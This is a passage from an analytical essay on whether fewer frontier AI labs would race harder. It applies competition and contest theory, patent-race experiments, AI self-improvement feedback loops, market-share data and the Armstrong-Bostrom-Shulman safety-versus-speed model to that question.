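In the longer games, full competition raised the investment of level players by about 10 percentage points (35 per cent) and lowered that of laggards by about 6 points (20 per cent). In the shorter games, it raised the investment of level players by 6 points and lowered that of laggards by 11. The difference between long and short games was statistically significant for laggards but not for level players. A laggard needs time to draw level and then get ahead, so it gains little from investing in a game that may end at any moment.

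This experiment is the best evidence for the escape-competition effect, because the researchers controlled both the degree of competition and the starting positions. But the players were mostly students who earned about 40 Swiss francs each, and the researchers took the payoffs directly from the model. The experiment shows that people respond to such payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. It doesn't show whether payoffs in a real industry are similar.

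A second experiment, with 118 people and games of exactly 50 rounds, looked at total innovation in the industry. Level players earned 100 points each without competition, 50 in a middle version and 0 with full competition. Each increase in competition cut the share of time that pairs spent level by about 5 percentage points. The leading player in each pair finished at an average of 11.7 technology steps without competition, 12.2 in the middle version and 13.5 with full competition. Total innovation therefore rose with each increase in competition. The model allows for this if copying is easy enough, but the experiment reproduced only the rising half of the inverted-U.

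The time left to play also seemed to matter. Early in these games, players who were one step behind invested most under full competition, apparently because they hoped to get ahead later. Towards the end, they invested most without competition. The researchers do not treat this as firm evidence, since by then a player's position depended on earlier choices as well as luck.

### From profit margins to AI labs

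The result about level firms is the most useful one for AI. When two labs have similar models, customers can switch between them, so neither can charge much more than the other. A lab that pulls ahead can charge more for a while. The theoretical model, the experiment and, less firmly, the British data all suggest that level labs will spend more on research as the profits from staying level shrink. This supports the counterargument's claim about closeness.

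None of this research supports the claim that firms innovate harder when there are fewer of them. The horizontal axis of the inverted-U shows profit margins, not the number of firms. Every industry in the model has two firms, and it moves along the curve when they start or stop undercutting each other, without any firm entering or leaving. The experimenters noted that they could have varied the number of players, but they varied the payoffs instead.

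Griffith and Van Reenen explain why margins and the number of firms are not interchangeable measures of competition. Both depend on deeper causes, such as how readily customers switch and how hard it is to enter the market. If customers become less loyal, margins fall, and some firms may then leave because the market can no longer support them all. The industry then has tougher competition but fewer firms. If entry becomes harder, the number of firms may also fall while margins rise.

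Griffith and Van Reenen mention that the inverted-U in the British data also appears with the Herfindahl index, which is high when a few firms hold most of the market. Taken at face value, this would mean that moderately concentrated industries innovate most, which doesn't quite support either side of the argument about AI labs. But according to the original paper, concentration figures based on British sales alone could be badly wrong.

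If anything, fewer labs might be expected to race less under the model. Three labs may find it easier than ten to keep prices up, even without talking to each other. Each would then earn more from staying level, so D would be smaller and each would put less into research. Fewer labs would race harder only if something outside the model outweighed this effect, such as each lab having a better chance of winning. Economists have studied that possibility in contests and patent races. Because the model has only two firms, it also cannot show the effect of a third firm that is level with them. The third firm might spur the other two by threatening to overtake them, or discourage them by lowering their odds of winning.

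The profit from taking the lead may matter more to AI labs than today's margins. In the numerical example, going from perfect collusion to a full price war raises a level firm's effort from 0.62 to 1.00. Quadrupling the leader's profit while keeping the price war raises it to 2.37. If labs expect a future market far bigger than the present one, what they now earn by staying level is a small factor in how hard they try to innovate.

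AI labs that fall behind can catch up quickly, as Google did in the autumn. In the model, easier copying (a higher h) keeps firms level more of the time but makes each of them try less hard to innovate, because leads don't last. Labs that are level because they copy each other easily should therefore race less than labs that are equally level because each has made its own discoveries at about the same pace.

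The cost of frontier models may also weaken the effect of competition. In a Banque de France working paper, Askenazy, Cahn and Irac (2008) built a similar model in which the inverted-U is flatter when innovations are relatively costly. Few innovations cost more than training a leading AI model, although the companies that do it are also unusually well funded.

The 2005 model assumes that a leader can never get more than one step ahead, so its leader does no research. That assumption clearly fails for AI, where leaders can extend their lead, as OpenAI often has. A more general version of the theory lets the gap grow without limit, but it has no neat formulas and does not guarantee an inverted-U. The 2005 model therefore gives little support to the idea that a lab with a long lead will relax and spend its time on safety, because the model's leader relaxes by assumption.

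The curve also doesn't measure safety. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, and in their model faster innovation means faster growth. Firms in the model have only one kind of effort, so they can't choose between doing more research and doing it less carefully. A lab that sped up by hiring a hundred researchers would look the same on the graph as one that sped up by skipping a month of tests.

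## Does each contestant try harder when there are fewer?

Contest theory, the branch of economics about people or firms who spend resources to win a prize, deals with the number of rivals, which the two-firm model of 2005 leaves out. The economist Gordon Tullock published its simplest model in 1980. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort, so a contestant who makes a quarter of the effort wins a quarter of the time. The winner gets a prize worth V, and everyone pays for their effort, win or lose.

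### Effort in the simplest contest

Suppose one contestant puts in x and its rivals together put in Y. Its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

The contestant raises x until one more unit of effort, which costs 1, adds only 1 to its expected winnings. That happens when

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If all n contestants are identical, each chooses the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives

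effort per contestant = (n − 1)V/n²

total effort = (n − 1)V/n.

With a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

To see why each contestant tries less hard when there are more of them, suppose that ten contestants each put in 25, the amount each would put in if there were only two. The total is then 250, and one more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by only 0.36 percentage points. With a prize of 100, that gain is worth 0.36, which is less than the unit of effort it takes, so all ten cut back until each puts in 9.

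Both sides of the argument about AI labs can therefore be right, because one may mean the effort of each lab and the other the total effort. Going from ten contestants to three more than doubles the effort of each but cuts total effort by about a quarter. Going from two to one removes the need for effort, because the remaining contestant has no rivals.

In experiments with this contest, players usually spend more than the formula predicts, and their combined spending often exceeds the value of the prize. The spending levels in the table are therefore probably too low for real contestants.

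### Paying up front or along the way

The fall in effort per contestant also depends on when contestants pay for their research. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the theory of research races to models by Loury (1979) and by Lee and Wilde (1980). In both models, the first firm to make a discovery wins, and each firm chooses its research effort once. Loury's firms pay the whole cost at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay as they go and stop when one of them wins.

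That difference reverses the result. Suppose an effort of e produces discoveries at an average rate of e a year and costs e²/2, either once or every year. With a prize of 1 and no interest, a firm that pays once chooses an effort of √(n − 1)/n, which falls from 0.50 with two firms to 0.30 with ten. A firm that pays every year chooses (n − 1)/(n − ½), which rises from 0.67 with two firms to 0.95 with ten. When many firms are paying every year, one of them will probably win soon, so each firm gains little by pacing itself and won't have to pay for long.

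AI labs have both upfront and ongoing costs. Contracts for chips and data centres commit them years ahead, as in Loury's model, although a lab that lost the race could still rent out its chips. Salaries and electricity are closer to the ongoing costs in Lee and Wilde's model. It is therefore plausible that each lab tries harder when there are fewer labs, but this doesn't follow from theory alone.

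### What a gap does to effort

Closeness has a more consistent effect on effort than the number of contestants does. Suppose Tullock's contest has two contestants competing for a prize V, and each unit of effort by the stronger one counts as k units. Both then put in kV/(k + 1)². With a prize of 100, each puts in 25 if they are equal and 16 if the stronger one is four times as effective. Each of five equal contestants would also put in 16, so one rival with four times the strength discourages a contestant as much as four equal rivals do. The stronger contestant also reduces its effort, because it will probably win anyway. Total effort is only 32 in the uneven contest, compared with 80 among the five. A gap in strength therefore lowers both individual and total effort, while adding equal rivals lowers individual effort but raises the total.

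Tullock's contestants choose their effort once, whereas AI labs can respond as others move ahead or fall behind. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race with many stages, in which progress depends partly on luck. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a race with two stages, where the leader does more research than the follower and both speed up if the follower catches up.

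A small numerical example shows why. Two firms each need two advances to win a prize of 1. They pay for their effort as they go, with the same costs as before. With these costs, a firm's best effort equals the amount it gains from its next advance.

| Position | Value of the position | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both need two advances | 0.26 each | 0.36 each |
| One firm needs one, the other needs two | leader 0.62, follower 0.08 | leader 0.38, follower 0.25 |
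| Both need one advance | 0.33 each | 0.67 each |

When both firms need one more advance to win, each position is worth 0.33, so winning the whole prize adds 0.67. A leader's position is already worth 0.62, so winning adds only 0.38. The follower eases off because its next advance would only bring it level, raising the value of its position from 0.08 to 0.33, a gain of 0.25.

How hard a firm tries depends on how close it is to the finish as well as how close it is to its rival. The two firms are level at the start, but they try little more than half as hard then as when both are one advance from winning.

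### When a small lead ends the race

Followers keep trying in these models partly because they might get lucky. Without luck, even a small lead can end the race. Suppose progress depends only on spending, and each firm can see what the other spends. The leader can then match any increase in spending and stay in front. A follower that kept going would pay for research and still lose, so it does better to quit at once, and the leader then has no reason to hurry.

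*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) softened this result by letting followers jump ahead. In its model, firms that are nearly even compete vigorously, but if one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out. A follower might overtake the leader for two reasons. Research may proceed in distinct steps, so a firm that is behind on the current step can still finish the next one first. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader responds. AI labs create such a delay when they keep their best models private.

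Two years later, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) went further. In its model, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition on it is confined to the first stage. A lab in that position would go no faster than it would alone, so it would not be racing. This supports the idea that a clear leader relaxes more strongly than the 2005 model does, because here the leader could extend its lead but chooses not to hurry.

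But the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions, including those about initial conditions, market power and what firms know about each other. Thompson and Kuhn, who reviewed this literature, say its predictions diverge strongly. In some models the trailing firm drops out almost immediately, while in others both firms keep racing, with one ahead.

### Patent races in the laboratory

Experiments also disagree about which prediction is right. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found "only limited support to the theory". Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap between players as the model predicts, and a wide gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Level players invested more near the finish, but this may have had nothing to do with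 being level, because players in general invested more as they progressed.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) used a game without luck and got results closer to theory. In Montreal, 94 people played 470 two-player races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of money, and players who finished together with equal points split it. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each also received a free point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

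If the players start level, the theory predicts that both will buy two points every round and finish after six rounds, having spent 9.6 between them. If one starts two points ahead, the theory predicts that the other will quit immediately and the leader will buy one point a round, finishing after 14 rounds at a cost of 2.8. The head start would more than double the length of the race and cut spending by about 70 per cent.

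Effort differed less sharply among real players than the theory predicts, but the order was the same. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort was about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. Those who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. Pairs still wasted money in the unequal races, where the theory predicts no waste.

Followers also seem to have learned to give up. In the longer races, their average effort was 1.10 when the session began with those races and 0.59 when it ended with them. AI labs get no practice rounds, so labs that are behind may act more like the inexperienced players and keep trying.

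These two experiments give moderate support for the claim that level rivals try hardest. But Zizzo's players fitted the theory badly, and the AI industry probably resembles Zizzo's game more than Kassab and Xie's, since a lab cannot be sure what a training run will produce.

Two other experiments that Kassab and Xie review complicate the link between closeness and racing. Silipo (2005) let players cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, although they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This is evidence against the view that closeness makes cooperation harder, at least early in a race. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) studied races that continue indefinitely and offer one prize after another. Their players responded less to changes in the game than the standard theory predicts.

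The number of prizes may matter more than either result suggests. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, found that when every round had a prize, players who were behind tried harder than leaders, which they call a revenge effect. When a single large prize depended on the whole contest, falling behind intimidated players instead. If AI labs compete afresh with each generation of models, a lab that loses one round may push harder in the next.

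### The N-effect

All these races had two players, so they can't show whether the number of contestants affects effort. Psychologists have tested this more directly. Garcia and Tor (2009), in *The N-Effect*, gave 74 students at the University of Michigan an easy quiz and promised $5 to the fastest 20 per cent. Some believed they had 10 competitors and others 100. The first group took 29 seconds on average and the second 33, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

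The share of winners was the same in both groups, so a lower chance of winning can't explain the difference. Garcia and Tor argue that people compare themselves with others, and that the comparison matters more to them among a few rivals than in a crowd. In a real winner-take-all contest, a larger field would also lower everyone's odds, as in Tullock's formula, so the two effects would together reduce each contestant's effort.

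Their other studies had similar results. They asked 47 students to imagine a five-kilometre run in which the top tenth would win $1,000. The students expected to try harder against 50 runners (5.4 out of 7) than against 500 (4.9), though the difference was clear only among those who often compare themselves with others. In another study, 50 students imagined a contest to make the most new Facebook friends in a week. They rated their motivation at 4.1 out of 7 with 10 competitors and 2.0 with 10,000.

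Garcia and Tor also found lower average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in states with more candidates per test centre. This is weaker evidence, because states differ in many ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for. A short reasoning test taken by 1,383 Michigan students in 22 sittings provides a better comparison, and scores were also lower when more people sat it together.

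The main weakness in applying this effect to AI labs is the size of the groups studied. The smallest pool in the experiments had 10 competitors, and Garcia and Tor accept that they do not know the limits of the effect, so extending it to a choice between three labs and eight is a guess. A lab is also an organisation with investors and a budget rather than a single person, although the people who run it may well compare themselves with the heads of rival labs.

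### Ten thousand programming contests

Much larger numbers come from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly with others in the same room. Every room got the same problems, but some people didn't turn up, so the researchers could compare rooms whose sizes differed more or less by accident.

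The mean score was 283, and each extra competitor lowered the average by about 4.6 points. Going from 15 people to 20 would therefore lower it by about 8 per cent. The researchers attribute this to weaker incentives, although they measured scores, not effort. The fall was about as large in contests without cash prizes, where people competed for rankings and reputation.

Adding competitors hardly changed the best score in the room. Everyone did a little worse, but each extra competitor added another attempt that might turn out exceptionally well. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) had already combined these two effects in one model. If each attempt were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, the expected best score would be 67 with two attempts, 75 with three and 91 with ten.

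Extra attempts help most when nobody knows the right approach. About half of the TopCoder problems drew on one field of knowledge and had fairly standard solutions. Each added competitor lowered the best score on these problems by about 5.5 points, but raised the best score by about 2 points on problems that combined fields, such as geometry and graph theory. The average score fell on both kinds of problem, by 8.1 points per added competitor on the single-field problems and 2.3 on the combined ones.

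Frontier AI research has many problems without standard solutions, so having more labs might make the best model better even if each lab tried less hard. But TopCoder's competitors worked separately with equal time, whereas an extra AI lab competes for the same scarce chips and researchers. Also, 99 per cent of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study does not test a field of three.

In a follow-up study of TopCoder, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that most contestants did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If frontier labs resemble those top contestants, adding rivals could make them try harder. One theoretical reason is that a larger field raises the expected performance of the runner-up, so a contestant has to do more to win (Korpeoglu, 2015).

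### Why two finalists are often enough

Some economists have nonetheless recommended very small contests. Boudreau and colleagues cite Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003), in whose models of research tournaments the ideal number of competitors is two. Without a second contestant, the first would have no reason to try hard. A third weakens the incentives of the other two and adds to the sponsor's costs of running the contest and judging the entries.

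These models describe what is best for a sponsor who wants a good result. Someone who worries that AI is moving too fast wants almost the opposite, so the same theory gives that person a reason to worry about duopolies. The models also deal with contestants the sponsor has selected. If two labs are left because others dropped out, one might be far ahead of the other, and then neither would have much reason to hurry.

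### Risk from the fastest lab and risk from all of them

If the main danger comes from the lab that reaches some dangerous capability first, the risk depends on how much that lab hurries, so effort per lab is the relevant measure. In Tullock's contest, each lab's effort is 22.2 with three labs and 9 with ten, which makes the smaller field more dangerous. But if any lab could cause a disaster, and its risk rises in proportion to its effort, the overall risk depends on total effort. That is 66.7 with three labs and 90 with ten, so the larger field is more dangerous. Total effort also affects how soon any lab reaches the capability, if discoveries depend partly on luck.

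Risk might rise faster than effort, however. A lab in a slight hurry may drop only its least useful tests, but as it hurries more, it may drop tests that would have caught something serious. If each lab's risk rises with the square of its effort, the squares add up to 1,250 for two labs, 1,481 for three, 1,280 for five and 810 for ten. Under that assumption, three is the worst number, even when every lab's risk counts. Nobody has measured how risk rises with effort at AI labs, so the squaring is only an illustration, but a modest change in that relationship is enough to make three labs riskier than ten rather than safer.

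## Would the first lab to arrive take the whole market?

A race between two or three AI labs is fierce only if the prize is close to winner-take-all, as in Tullock's contest. If the second lab to build a very capable model would earn nearly as much as the first, neither would have much reason to hurry to finish a few weeks sooner.

*Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article with data up to October 2024, gives several reasons to expect a dominant lab. Training a leading model is expensive but running it is cheap, so a lab with many customers can spread the training cost among them. Users get used to one system and may not bother to switch. Early leaders have also secured scarce chips, data and researchers. The most dramatic possibility is an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab uses each new model to build the next one even faster.

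### AI that does AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

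Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models for a better one. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the results of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

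The tasks that AI can't do well limit the gain from those it can. If AI made nine tenths of the work ten times faster and the rest no faster, the work as a whole would go only about five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company wrote "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor without people.

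Anthropic nevertheless has a lot at stake in getting there. It filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi summarises the company's core business plan as "closing the loop" and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A feedback loop can exist without running away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. It depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a lab needs less computing to reach a given capability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Let a be the percentage change in the rate of new improvements that follows directly, as researchers build on what they know or run out of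 easy ideas. Let b be the percentage rise in AI capability, and c the percentage rise in new improvements from each 1 per cent of added capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to the efficiency a lab already has. If efficiency rises by 10 per cent but the rate of new improvements rises by only 8 per cent, each year's improvements are a smaller fraction of existing efficiency, and growth slows. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. Raising c to 1.4 brings the total to 1.1, and progress speeds up.

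Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that AI is below the threshold. They calculate that, to reach it, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, and estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so at the estimated rate productivity would more than triple in a year, but the threshold requires a sevenfold rise. The 9 per cent estimate relies on gains reported by engineers, who may exaggerate. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it judged that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence about the overall risk.

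The estimate is also rising, so the September result is a better guide to the present than to next year. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors considered whether shortages of data, computing or experiments might stop an acceleration. They found no overwhelming evidence that any of these would, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Fast progress alone doesn't show whether the first lab would take the whole market. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number much like the reproduction number for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that compound, and below 1 the effect dies down. In the paper's simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress without changing that number.

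### Would acceleration make a lead permanent?

Even a self-sustaining loop would not automatically give the first lab a permanent lead. Suppose two labs follow the same path, with one two months behind. However steep the path becomes, the second lab still reaches every point two months after the first, but the capability gap between them widens as progress speeds up. The gap is about 2 points on the Epoch index when progress is 14 points a year, and about 17 points when it is 100 points a year.

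The first lab's lead becomes permanent only if it uses its two months to put the second on a worse path. It might buy the chips its rival needed or win over its rival's customers. How much it can do depends partly on how long one turn of the loop takes. If building each new model takes three months, a two-month lead is less than one turn. The time per turn also matters in the most extreme scenario, in which capability heads towards infinity within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that this can happen only if the time for each turn rapidly approaches zero.

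### Revenue, chips and customers

In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which buys chips that help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already operating within individual AI firms.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In April the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and it later agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for computing. By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors, and it still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments.

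Customers move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. This gives a lab a strong reason not to delay a release, but it also means that a lab now earns very little from a lead it held last year. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent to 45 per cent in the third quarter, when thezvi thinks its models had become less competitive in practice.

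### Why leads leak away

The record so far gives little reason to expect one lab to take the whole market. Leads among the top labs have usually lasted weeks, and Google went from well behind to first place in about a month. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a leader often speeds up its followers. They write mainly about the United States and China, but most of their examples concern companies.

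OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors shifted their efforts to it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Labs can also copy by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, by Anthropic's own count.

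Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly to competitors. Firms have held leads for decades in the machines that print advanced chips, because those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to write down. A lasting lead in AI would therefore more likely come from chips and electricity than from ideas. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would prevent others from distilling it, just when the research loop mattered most.

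Customers do not seem to be locked in either. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI has the features that helped a few companies dominate search and social media. Unlike a social network, a chatbot generally does not become more useful as more people join. AI labs also find it harder to improve their models using conversations than search companies did to improve their results using clicks. And because AI services charge for use, a newcomer can undercut them. The paper warns, however, that incumbents could gain these advantages if AI products come to rely on customers' private data. Three of the four authors had advised technology firms on competition cases, and Farronato later joined an Anthropic advisory council, so they are not entirely disinterested.

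Business customers often use several providers at once. In April 2026, executives told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model (*AI's endless game of thrones*). Prices have also fallen steeply. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. A lab with a secure monopoly would have had little need to cut prices.

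On present evidence, a lead brings a lab high earnings for a few months but no lasting control of the market. Automated research could change that, though nobody has shown that it will.

### What the leaders believe

The belief that second place is worthless is enough to cause a race. In Tullock's contest model, effort is proportional to the prize. If labs expect to share the ordinary market equally, a one-in-ten chance that there is an extra winner-take-all prize worth 1,000 justifies as much effort as the certainty of one worth 100. A lab's leaders can therefore race for a permanent lead even if they think one is unlikely.

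Several of them have said that building too little is the greater danger. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much, and that any surplus infrastructure would still be useful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought it riskier to build too slowly and be unprepared if superintelligence came early. Sam Altman wrote on X that November that OpenAI was more likely to suffer from too little computing power than from too much.

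Those three statements are about capacity, and a firm in any fast-growing market might say the same. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came closer to describing a race with a finish line. In a February 2025 memo reported by The New York Times, he told the staff working on Gemini that the final race to AGI was under way and recommended working 60 hours a week.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a country's temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. Anthropic had been bolder with investors. According to TechCrunch in April 2023, the company predicted in a fundraising document that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Google's recovery in autumn 2026 counts against that forecast, although the models that come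 after those of 2026 will test it more directly.

All five were also raising money, defending their spending, urging on staff or arguing for a policy, so they may have overstated what they believe. Their spending is harder to dismiss. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the capital spending plans of four large technology companies, which go largely towards chips and data centres.

| | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
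|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Together they planned to spend $720–740 billion. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, planned to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

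But ordinary demand explains part of this spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that the company could not meet all the demand for its data centres. Much of the new capacity will serve paying customers, including rival labs, so the totals do not measure how much anyone is spending to come first.

### What the runner-up keeps

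A small field gives each lab a better chance of the whole prize, but if the market is shared, it also leaves more for each loser. Tullock's contest can show which effect is stronger. Suppose the market is worth 100, the winner gets a fraction m of it, and the other labs split the rest equally. Every lab is then sure of at least the loser's share and competes only for the difference between that and the winner's. With n identical labs,

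effort per lab = 100 × (mn − 1)/n².

| Winner's share | Two labs | Three labs | Ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 25 | 22.2 | 9 |
| 70 per cent | 10 | 12.2 | 6 |
| 60 per cent | 5 | 8.9 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 5.6 | 4 |

If the winner takes the whole market, each lab tries hardest when there are only two. If the winner takes 70 per cent and the losers split the rest, each lab tries harder in a field of three than in a field of two, because a loser gets 15 per cent instead of 30. At 60 per cent, each of two labs tries no harder than each of ten. The claim that a few rivals race harder therefore holds better in a shared market with three labs than with two, and three labs have recently held first place.

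Actual market shares are hard to measure and depend on what one counts. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. If spending across the whole market were divided like that, three labs would still race harder than ten would, but much less hard than if the winner took the whole market.

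Even a respectable second-place share of the market might not earn Anthropic enough to cover its costs. The company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on use, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash and at risk of default. Google has its advertising business to support it, and would also earn money from Anthropic's success, as a shareholder and as a supplier with $111 billion in computing contracts.

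## Do models of the AI race favour fewer labs or more?

In Tullock's contest and the patent races, the worst outcome for a lab is that it pays for its research and loses. Models of the AI race add the risk that hurrying causes a disaster for everyone. An extra lab makes that disaster more likely in some of these models but not in others, depending on how each model works.

### Trading safety for speed

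*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of these models. In it, n teams each have a random capability between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, because the other teams never finish.

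The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, while its capability can add up to µ. Dropping every precaution therefore rarely changes who wins when µ is 8, but often does when µ is 1.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

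Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also becomes more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

(ε/µ) × s × e = ε × (1/n), so s = µ/(e × n),

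or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. An extra team therefore makes everyone less careful. Cutting corners is no more useful than before, but it costs less, because each team is less likely to be the winner whose low safety does the damage.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team, Δ. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. The number of teams affects safety only through this lead, which tends to be smaller in a larger field, averaging µ/4 among three teams and µ/11 among ten. This version of the model therefore supports the claim that closeness drives racing, but not the claim that having few rivals does.

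In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take risks, hoping the others are weak too. With enmity at 0.5, the three versions give these probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | µ | Two teams | Three teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
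| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 82% |
| No capabilities | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Everyone's | 8 | 6% | 9% | 26% |

An extra team never lowers the risk when teams know nothing about capabilities or know every team's. When they know only their own, an extra team raises the risk if µ is low and lowers it if µ is high. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. But an extra team lowers the risk only in races that are already fairly safe. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 per cent. Ten are safer than three only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is about 0.5 per cent.

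Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help. They see a case for splitting teams only in special circumstances, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. In the version where teams know nothing, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so three teams with an enmity of 0.9 take the same precautions as nine with an enmity of 0.3. The model treats enmity and the number of teams as independent. If people in a small field dislike each other more, as the counterargument supposes, some or all of the benefit of having fewer teams disappears.

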